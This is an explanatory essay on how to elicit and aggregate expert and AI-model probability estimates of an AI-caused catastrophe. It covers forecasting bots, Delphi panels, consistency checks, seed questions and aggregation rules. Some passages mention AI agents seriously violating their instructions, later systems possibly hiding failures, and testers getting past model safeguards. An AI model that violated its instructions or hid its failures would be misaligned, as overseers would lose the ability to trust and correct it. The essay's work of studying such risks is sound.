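Nobody knows how many questions in either contest had a true chance below 1%, because an outcome doesn't reveal the probability behind it. The institute's announcement also doesn't give separate scores for very low forecasts. Even a whole season of rare-event questions would provide little evidence about chances this small. Metaculus scored bots on 297 questions in the spring of 2026. If all of them had been about independent rare events and none had happened, then by the rule of three, the results would have ruled out only chances above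 about 1%.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, with at most one from each model family. The four models at launch came from only two developers, OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). Each model chooses its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO publishes the unweighted median of the four estimates.

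AIRO's main question is about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. On September 10, 2026, the median estimate was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. AIRO also covers smaller disasters, but those can qualify through economic damage alone. For example, it treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

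For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, and since neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, and all three were well above the 2% that LEAP's median expert gave.

The Forecasting Research Institute argued that the results on ForecastBench give "some basis" for trusting AI forecasts. It also pointed out that models can take account of the latest news and, because they don't get tired, can answer far more questions than people can. It described AIRO as a supplement to human estimates.

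### The jump after the first year

The 12-month figure looks strangely low compared with the others. The table converts AIRO's medians to annual hazards. It does the same for AIRO's forecasts of a catastrophe from any cause, which were 0.04%, 1.1%, 8.5% and 19% for the same dates. The last column is the difference between the two hazards.

| Period | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | Other causes |
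|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| September 2027 to 2030 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.24% | 0.10% |

The estimated risk from AI rises fourteenfold after the first year. Some increase makes sense, because the AI systems of 2030 will probably be much more capable than those of 2027. The risk estimates from AIRO's models do rise with capability. When each model's forecast was made on the assumption that the best AI in March 2027 would score at the 75th percentile of that model's own capability forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

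But to get from 0.01% in the first year to a total of 0.47% by the end of 2030, a smoothly rising hazard would have to nearly triple every year. By the end of 2030 it would be about 0.5% a year, well above the average that the models' forecasts imply for the next two decades. Such a peak is possible if the arrival of very powerful AI is the most dangerous moment, but the forecasts for other causes show a similar pattern. Their hazard rises sixfold after the first year and then falls by almost half. Better AI doesn't obviously explain why nuclear war or a natural pandemic should become six times as likely in September 2027.

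A disaster also takes time to kill a tenth of humanity. If it took six months, only disasters that began in the first half of the year would count towards the 12-month figure. That would halve the figure, but most of the jump would remain unexplained.

At least part of the jump is probably an artefact. The phrase "within 12 months" may lead the models to answer almost zero, while "by 2030" may lead them to give a more noticeable number. The table doesn't show this for certain, because the difference between two medians need not match the difference between any one model's estimates, and a war that AI helped to cause might be counted under other causes. The institute could easily test this by asking fresh copies of each model about each year separately.

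### Panels of AI experts

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts in a Delphi study with AI models. They gave each of five panelists a persona, such as a malware specialist or a former intelligence analyst. In the full procedure, another AI model summarises the panelists' answers and reasoning between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested panels on questions with known answers, using a single round. Three cybersecurity benchmarks had published how often various AI agents succeeded at tasks such as finding software flaws. The researchers hid one success rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Using the other agents' average success rate as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

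The panels' estimates depended on the models' information about the agents. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true values was above 0.9 with full information but fell below zero when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark. The panels were less good at estimating their own uncertainty, and their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

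Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts:

| Question | How the AI panels compared with people |
|---|---|
| Chance that criminals develop working malware with AI help | GPT-5.1 was 5 percentage points from one human panel on average. The two human panels were 17 points apart. |
| Ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks | The AI panels were close to people on probabilities but differed more on the number of attackers and attempts. |
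| Rise in sea level from melting ice sheets | The AI panels' medians for 2050 with strong warming were about 65 mm, and the human median was 120 mm. |

In the ransomware study, the AI panels' first estimates of the ransom were much too low. The instructions gave a typical payment of 550,000 dollars and said that 30% of victims pay. Most panelists multiplied the two, although the question was only about victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the panelists' written reasoning, reworded the question and got answers much closer to the human ones. With a human panel, they would have had to bring the experts back to answer the new question.

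None of these experiments tested very small probabilities. In the malware study, the average estimates ranged from about 27% to 82%. An error of five percentage points is modest in that range, but it is about 17 times the size of a 0.3% estimate. Errors would probably be smaller near zero, but the experiments don't show by how much. The AI and human panels also disagreed most about distant dates and open-ended counts, and estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 requires judgments about both.

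### Fast growth that suddenly stops

More capable models may even be worse at some forecasts that involve extremes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 models on forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as cases in an epidemic. The models gave five values for each quantity, including one with an estimated 90% chance of being higher than the true value.

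More capable models were better at forecasting measles outbreaks in the United States from 1928 to 1962 two weeks ahead, but worse 20 weeks ahead. At 20 weeks, they predicted that growth would continue, and their 90th-percentile forecasts were much too high. The same thing happened with simulated epidemics, but more capable models did better on simulated quantities that grew steadily before they fell.

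Subject knowledge didn't always improve the models' forecasts. When Merrill and colleagues asked directly about episodes of hyperinflation, the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tests. But when forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation and still followed the trend, giving middle values about seven million times too high.

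Yes-or-no questions can hide such mistakes. Suppose two forecasters both give a 95% chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 cases, and it ends at 1,200. They get the same score, even if one thought a million cases quite possible and the other didn't. In a computer strategy game, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse when the researchers scored the whole range of values they forecast. ForecastBench has so far used yes-or-no questions, though the institute planned to add questions about ranges in the fall of 2026.

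This could make AI models overestimate catastrophes, because a catastrophe lies at the far end of the scale of possible harm. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. Expecting slower progress would usually lower an estimate of near-term risk, so it isn't clear whether AIRO's estimates are likely to be too high or too low.

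### Testing for consistency

Researchers can check AI models' probability estimates for contradictions, as they do with people's. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of rapid AI progress, a 1% risk of catastrophe if progress is rapid, and a 0.1% risk otherwise. Its overall estimate of the risk should then be the weighted average, 0.28%.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a test of this rule on seven models, with 1,590 prompts for each. The questions came with short records, such as an inspection log, from which the exact answers could be calculated. The researchers asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust its answers to fit each other. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent, with an average gap equivalent to about 8% in the odds. A gap of that size would turn 0.28% into 0.30%. The average gap for Claude Opus 5.5 was about 13%.

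Within every model, larger contradictions tended to go with larger errors, so the test can help find unreliable answers even when nobody knows the correct ones. Longer reasoning didn't make models more consistent. Even a model that can combine numbers from an inspection log may lack good numbers for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Models that search for information and forecast real events still make contradictory forecasts. For example, they may rate a candidate as more likely to win by at least five percentage points than by at least one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that makes related forecasts more consistent and more accurate by revising them together, using the reasoning behind each.

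Training can also reduce some contradictions and increase others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a small model to forecast. By one measure, contradictions fell by 67% on questions where one event implies another, but rose by 46% on questions about an event and its opposite. The second kind of contradiction is especially serious when probabilities are near zero. If a model gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance and its absence a 99% chance, the second answer implies a 1% risk, more than three times the first.

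In one experiment, a new answer format moved the public's median estimate of extinction from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Researchers don't yet seem to have repeated this experiment on AI models. It would be much easier than with people, because researchers could test each format on a fresh copy of the model that doesn't remember earlier answers. They could try hundreds of combinations of formats and examples within a day.

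### Many answers, shared mistakes

Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the random variation in its answers, but not an error it makes every time. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw a summary of one another's answers, personas on the same model differed by 0.5 points and the models by 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Adding weaker models doesn't solve the problem either. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the Metaculus contest, they lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did.

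Different models may also share errors because they are trained on much of the same text. That text includes human estimates of AI risk, and a model that searches the web can find more estimates, including AIRO's own from the week before. If AIRO and LEAP give similar numbers, the reason may only be that expert estimates influenced the models' answers. The gap between their figures for 2050 shows that the models don't simply copy LEAP's median, but it doesn't show which figure is more accurate.

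AI forecasters may be less reliable on conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if a government adopted a certain policy. Alexander reported that when the institute tested this about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected this skill to improve gradually as models get more capable, but thought AI was still worse at it than the top superforecasters. AIRO's preliminary forecasts for several policies are harder to trust than its main figures.

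Strategy games could give AI models some of the feedback on rare events that neither they nor people get from the real world. The institute uses Freeciv, a game in which players build empires, because researchers can restart it repeatedly from the same position. If they played on from one position 10,000 times and an empire collapsed in ten of the games, the chance of collapse would be about 0.1%, and they could check whether a model's estimate was closer to 0.1% or 1%. Doing well would show that a model can judge small probabilities in a world with fixed rules, but it might still misjudge the chance of an AI catastrophe, which depends on technology that doesn't exist yet and on how people respond to it.

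## How should an AI risk elicitation be run?

Neither people nor AI models have a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and no elicitation procedure can give them one. But an organiser can avoid asking vague questions, choosing a one-sided panel, using a format that influences the answers, and waiting until the answers are in to decide how to combine them. Researchers have tried most of the steps in the table on other subjects, but hardly any on probabilities below 1%.

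| Step | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the event and date | Unclear questions create false disagreement | Tested in engineering |
| 2. Choose a mixed panel | People recruited in one way may share a bias | Averaging tested, best mix unknown |
| 3. Train the panel | Few people are used to small probabilities | Tested on short-run questions |
| 4. Score it on seed questions | Some experts are badly overconfident | Tested for ranges; a proposal for rare events |
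| 5. Elicit in private | The method can move the answer | Format effects tested; publishing the gap is a proposal |
| 6. Discuss | People may have understood the question differently | Tested, but seldom brings AI forecasters together |
| 7. Elicit again | People can revise without having to agree | Widely used, untested for tiny probabilities |
| 8. Combine by a fixed rule | The choice of rule can decide the result | Tested for ranges, not for tiny probabilities |
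| 9. Check for contradictions | They reveal slips | Tested on questions with known answers |
| 10. Report a range | One figure hides the disagreement | Proposal |

### Before anyone gives a number

The question should state how many people must die, how quickly, what counts as AI causing it, and whether the catastrophe has to begin or end by the deadline. When engineers assessed the same ammonia plant, using the same assumptions cut the gap between their estimates for one pipe from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6.

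It also helps to ask about several sizes of catastrophe. The 2022 tournament asked about the death of a tenth of humanity and about a population below 5,000, with nothing in between. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the plans Morris described, suspected that many forecasters answering the second question were imagining the death of about 99% of people, which would leave 80 million alive.

The event being forecast should also match the decision the estimate will inform. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that a California law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage. An estimate of the probability that a tenth of humanity dies is almost no use for assessing that risk.

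Hanea and Nane recommend a dry run with one or two specialists, who can spot ambiguous wording. These specialists can't join the panel because they have seen the seed questions.

A panel of about 40 could include AI researchers, specialists in biology and computer security, reliability engineers and superforecasters. The organiser should recruit them through several networks and publish each group's median, since the experts of 2022 came disproportionately from one movement. AI models can form a separate panel. Jackson and colleagues point out that these forecasters would be the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and mixing their answers with the human ones would hide that conflict.

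Training can be short. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores in the Good Judgment Project by 6% to 11%, though this gain may not carry over to tiny probabilities.

 

Intelligence analysts who took calibration training gave better ranges afterwards, but became even more underconfident on yes-or-no questions. Panelists should therefore practise on both kinds of question, and on probabilities such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

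### Two kinds of seed question

Seed questions about AI can take two forms. The familiar one asks experts to give a range for a quantity that isn't known yet but soon will be. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions within the experts' own field, because nobody can look up or remember the answers.

| Range to estimate | What good answers show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
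| The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index three months from now | Realistic expectations of AI progress | Whether progress will lead to disaster |
| The number of incidents a public AI incident database adds next quarter | Knowledge of how often AI causes smaller harms | How often a small incident grows into a huge one |
| The share of attempts in which hired testers get past a new model's safeguards | Knowledge of how well present safeguards work | How many real attackers will try, and what they will do next |

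A usable score requires at least 15 such questions, on different subjects. If ten of them were about benchmark scores, one surprisingly good model could make every cautious expert look wrong at once. Questions that ask for a count should have fairly large answers. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number she can give is zero, so she can't express a 5% chance that the true count is below her lowest value. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also pointed out that the number of incidents reported depends on how many people report them.

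The other kind of seed would test small probabilities directly. An analyst would collect a large batch of similar cases, count how often a rare event happened, and ask the experts for the chance that it happened in a case picked at random. The batches would cover frequencies from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and the experts wouldn't know the frequency in any batch. The table lists target frequencies, which the analyst would reach by choosing suitable records or settings.

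| Yes-or-no event | Target frequency | What good answers show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a software flaw, picked at random from a public list, within a year | 1 in 100 | A sense of how rarely a known weakness leads to an attack | Whether anyone will attempt mass killing |
| An AI agent seriously violates its instructions during a task picked at random from a developer's logs | 1 in 10,000 | A sense of how rarely present systems fail | Whether later systems will fail more often or hide it |
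| A simulated outbreak that starts with ten cases infects a tenth of the population | 1 in 100,000 | A sense of how rarely a small disaster becomes enormous | Whether the simulation resembles the real world |

By the rule of three, checking an estimate of 1 in 100,000 against individual outcomes takes about 300,000 independent questions. Asking how often an event occurs in a batch of cases takes only one question per expert, because the analyst already has the frequency from records. If an expert says 1 in 1,000 and the recorded frequency is 1 in 100,000, her estimate is a hundred times too high. Measuring the frequency to within about 20% takes 100 events, or ten million cases for an event that happens once in 100,000. A simulation can easily supply that many cases, but only the largest AI developers have logs of that size.

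Suppose an expert answers 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.25% for events whose true frequencies are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. She has the order right, but her answers are much too close together, like the students' estimates of causes of death. If she then puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.3%, her earlier answers are a good reason not to rely on the difference between that and someone else's 0.03%. Using those answers to correct her 0.3% to about 0.002% would be a mistake without further evidence, because she may have reached the 0.3% by a different kind of reasoning.

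Hanea and Nane advise against combining range questions and yes-or-no questions in one score, so each expert should get a separate score for each type. Nobody has yet shown that either score predicts accuracy on one-off catastrophes. Until someone does, the organiser could use the question batches only to exclude people whose answers are typically wrong by more than a factor of ten, and weight everyone else equally.

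### Two formats and two routes

For the question about AI catastrophe itself, the organiser should randomly assign half the panel to answer in percentages and half in odds. Both halves should see the same examples of rare events, or none. The organiser should then publish both medians and their ratio. In 2022, a change of format and examples moved the public's median estimate 600,000-fold, and nobody knows how large the effect would be among experts.

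A panel of 40, split in half to compare two question formats, could detect only a fairly large effect. If experts' answers typically vary by a factor of ten in either direction, the two halves could differ by a factor of about four by chance alone. A fifty-fold difference would be clear evidence that the format matters, and any single estimate from the panel would then partly reflect the format used.

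Stan Pinsent, another commenter on the institute's plans, suggested asking people to choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down. This might help people who rarely think about such small probabilities, but it needs to be tested separately, since the list of options could influence the answers.

The organiser should also collect a direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe and a separate one built from steps, including a line for routes that nobody has listed. Half the panel should start with the direct question and half with the steps. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, studied a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each path to it. They found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. If everyone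 worked through the steps first, such people could pull down the panel's direct estimates too.

Suppose an expert directly estimates the probability of catastrophe at 0.3%, but the probabilities she gives for the steps leading to it imply 0.02%. She may have left a route to catastrophe out of the steps, or the direct question may have brought to mind a vivid story that inflated her answer. The analyst should show her the discrepancy and let her revise either figure. If the figures still differ, the analyst should publish both, because averaging them would hide the discrepancy, which is the most useful information.

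### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") for their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each expert studies the question and answers privately. The group then sees the anonymous answers and discusses the reasons for them. Everyone answers privately again, and the analyst combines the second answers with a formula. Nobody has to agree, so a confident speaker or a senior colleague has less power over the result than in a committee.

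Researchers have used the protocol in environmental risk assessment and political science. Discussion is unlikely to settle the main disagreement about AI, which persisted through four months of argument in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023. A more realistic aim is to find out whether experts are answering the same question. For example, one may count a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system, while another excludes it.

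Morris described a stricter kind of debate that might be more useful. Each side must show it understands an argument before replying to it, and both agree in advance which nearer-term events would change their minds. The organiser should keep the answers from both before and after the discussion, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it added information or only made the answers more alike.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

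Paying people after the deadline for accurate forecasts doesn't work for catastrophes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to asking employees how likely their firm is to go bankrupt and paying them only if it survives. The employees earn the most by answering zero, whatever they believe.

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, avoids this by paying people to predict another skilled panel's answer. In the experiment that Karger described, members of the public who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports that the questions covered topics such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices a few weeks ahead. When the researchers scored people's whole ranges instead of their middle values, reciprocal scoring still produced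 better forecasts than no incentive, but slightly worse ones than direct payment for accuracy.

Lehmann objected that this wasn't quite the method's intended use. Ordinary participants were predicting the answers of people they had reason to think knew better, so giving an honest best guess was an obvious strategy. Two equally skilled panels predicting each other might behave differently. He did report an encouraging result from Atanasov and colleagues, who found that scoring people against other forecasters' combined answers made their judgments of low-probability events more accurate than simply asking them did, and about as accurate as using the Brier score did.

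The method can reward forecasters who do no research. Karger and colleagues illustrated this with three forecasters who win a prize if their answers match. The forecasters win if they all research carefully and answer 500 million, but they also win if they all do nothing and answer zero. Karger and colleagues argued that the lazy solution fails if everyone knows that at least one forecaster is conscientious. They also recommended anonymous teams to stop friends from coordinating.

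Another difficulty is that forecasters lose money by using knowledge that the other panel lacks. Karger and colleagues addressed this by using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain document, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But forecasters of AI catastrophe can look up the medians from 2022 and 2026, and repeating one of those may be the safest way to win.

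The organiser should therefore ask each person separately for their own estimate and their prediction of the other panel's median, and pay only for the prediction. The payment should depend on the ratio of the prediction to the actual median. Karger and colleagues suggested using the squared difference, which works badly near zero. If the median is 0.01%, a prediction of 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten and a prediction of 0.0001% by a factor of a hundred, but the first has a squared error about 80 times as large.

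### Five estimates and three answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their mean is 4.2% and their median is 0.1%. The geometric mean of their odds, which averages orders of magnitude, is equivalent to a probability of about 0.12%.

The mean is right if one of the five experts has the correct probability and the analyst has no idea which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the rules of probability give 4.2%. The mean also keeps estimates for different periods consistent, so that the chance by 2030 and the chance of a first catastrophe from 2031 to 2050 add up to the chance by 2050, which isn't always true of medians. But one expert's answer accounts for almost 95% of the mean in this example. If she changed it from 20% to 10%, the mean would fall to 2.2%, while the expert at 0.001% could switch to one in a trillion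 without visibly changing the mean.

The median describes a panel's estimates well and is the safest summary when some answers may be typing errors or protest answers. But a median of 0.1% would stay the same whether the highest estimate was 2% or 90%, which is a serious drawback for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The geometric mean makes sense if all five experts are estimating the same thing and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Those assumptions would be reasonable for the failure rate of a pump, but they are harder to defend when the experts disagree about whether a danger exists at all. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extremely low answers. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.001% to one in a billion, the result would drop from 0.12% to about 0.02%. A single answer of zero would make the result zero, and the 2022 tournament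 had several such answers.

Some forecasting teams push a combined probability further from 50%, because averages of ordinary forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. This can badly distort probabilities near zero. One common formula raises the odds to a power, and with a power of 1.5 it would turn 0.1% into about 0.003%. An AI risk elicitation should not use this adjustment without evidence that it works for rare events.

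The choice of rule can decide a policy. The government in the earlier example could cut the risk by a tenth for a trillion dollars. At ten million dollars per expected death averted, the measure is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.125%. The mean of 4.2% is far above that threshold, and the other two figures are just below it. An organiser who chose the rule after seeing the answers could therefore choose the policy. To prevent this, the classical model requires everyone to commit to the rule beforehand, as Hanea and Nane explain.

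For decisions about expected losses, the mean is the best default, provided that the organiser publishes every individual estimate and also reports the mean without the highest one. Here that second mean would be 0.28%, still above the limit. The median should be reported too, as a description of opinion.

Before combining estimates, the analyst should ask people to correct any contradictions in their own answers. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues report that giving more weight to people whose estimates obey the rules of probability can improve a group's accuracy. There is no evidence that this works for tiny probabilities, so correcting the contradictions is safer than using them to weight people's answers.

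### Objections from a 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to discuss how to model the risks of advanced AI, mainly from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The participants wanted quantitative estimates but saw several obstacles to getting them.

One difficulty was the shortage of suitable experts. The participants thought good estimates require knowledge of both a field such as virology and what AI systems can do in it, and few people have both. They considered superforecasters a partial substitute, but doubted that general forecasting skill would be enough for highly technical questions. A mixed panel lets experts and superforecasters discuss the questions together, but experts who also understand AI would still be scarce.

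Elicitation is also expensive. Paying 40 people 150 dollars an hour for 20 hours each costs 120,000 dollars in fees alone. That is little compared with the cost of the policies at stake, but an organiser can't repeat it every month. The participants worried that the small field of risk modelling would struggle to keep up with AI.

The hardest objection to answer is that there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with. The participants suggested testing parts of a risk model instead, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' predictions. They also proposed changing each input to see whether the conclusion still holds. These tests can reveal bad estimates, but an estimate that passes them could still be wrong.

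Jackson and colleagues saw more promise in comparing several different models. Even if two models give different estimates of a risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in both. That would help in choosing between safeguards, but it can't show whether the risk is below a legal limit.

### Reporting a range and using it

An honest report on the five experts above would give the median of 1 in 1,000, the range of the middle three estimates (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100), and the one estimate of 1 in 5. It would also give the differences between estimates in the two formats and between direct and step-by-step estimates.

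The panel's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 describes disagreement among its members and probably understates the uncertainty. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) suggests widening an intuitive range by half on a logarithmic scale. In its example, a first guess of 20,000 to 100,000 for the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yards becomes about 13,000 to 150,000. The first range already contained the true figure of 89,214, so the example doesn't show that the correction works. The same rule would widen the panel's range from 0.01% to 1% to about 0.003% to 3%.

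A decision-maker can compare this range with the probability at which a measure becomes worth its cost. Each measure in the table would cut the risk by a tenth, and the government values lives as before.

| Cost of the measure | Worth buying if the risk is above | Compared with 0.003% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion dollars | 0.00125% | The whole range is above it, so buy |
| 1 trillion dollars | 0.125% | The range includes it, so the estimates don't settle the matter |
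| 50 trillion dollars | 6.25% | The whole range is below it, so don't buy on this ground |

For the trillion-dollar measure, the government has to decide which mistake would be worse. It could also look for a cheaper version, or pay for research that might narrow the range.

Using estimates to check whether a safety limit has been met requires more caution than using them to choose between measures. Jackson and colleagues argue that limits need upper-bound estimates, because models that cover only some routes to disaster tend to give a lower bound. If a regulator had set the limit at 1 in 1,000, this panel's range would not show that a company had met it. The panel's median equals that limit, but the upper end of the range would have to be below it.

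Some risk limits are too strict for any panel to verify. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If an AI panel's answers to the rare-event seed questions stopped tracking the true frequencies below 1 in 10,000, the organiser should report any lower estimate as "below 1 in 10,000". A regulator who required a risk below one in a million would then need another kind of evidence.

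Morris described a similar argument for precaution, in which a government should treat 0.000001% as if it were 0.001% if forecasters can't tell the two apart. Pinsent replied that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the other way round, so the rule would make governments too cautious. The seed batches could show which of these errors a particular panel tends to make, at least for ordinary rare events.

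The organiser should also publish the main assumptions behind the estimates, such as how capable AI will be by 2030 and how well safeguards work. Workshop participants generally agreed that estimates should be updated when new evidence appears, as well as on a fixed schedule. A much more capable model or a new kind of attack could make a panel's answers out of date within weeks.
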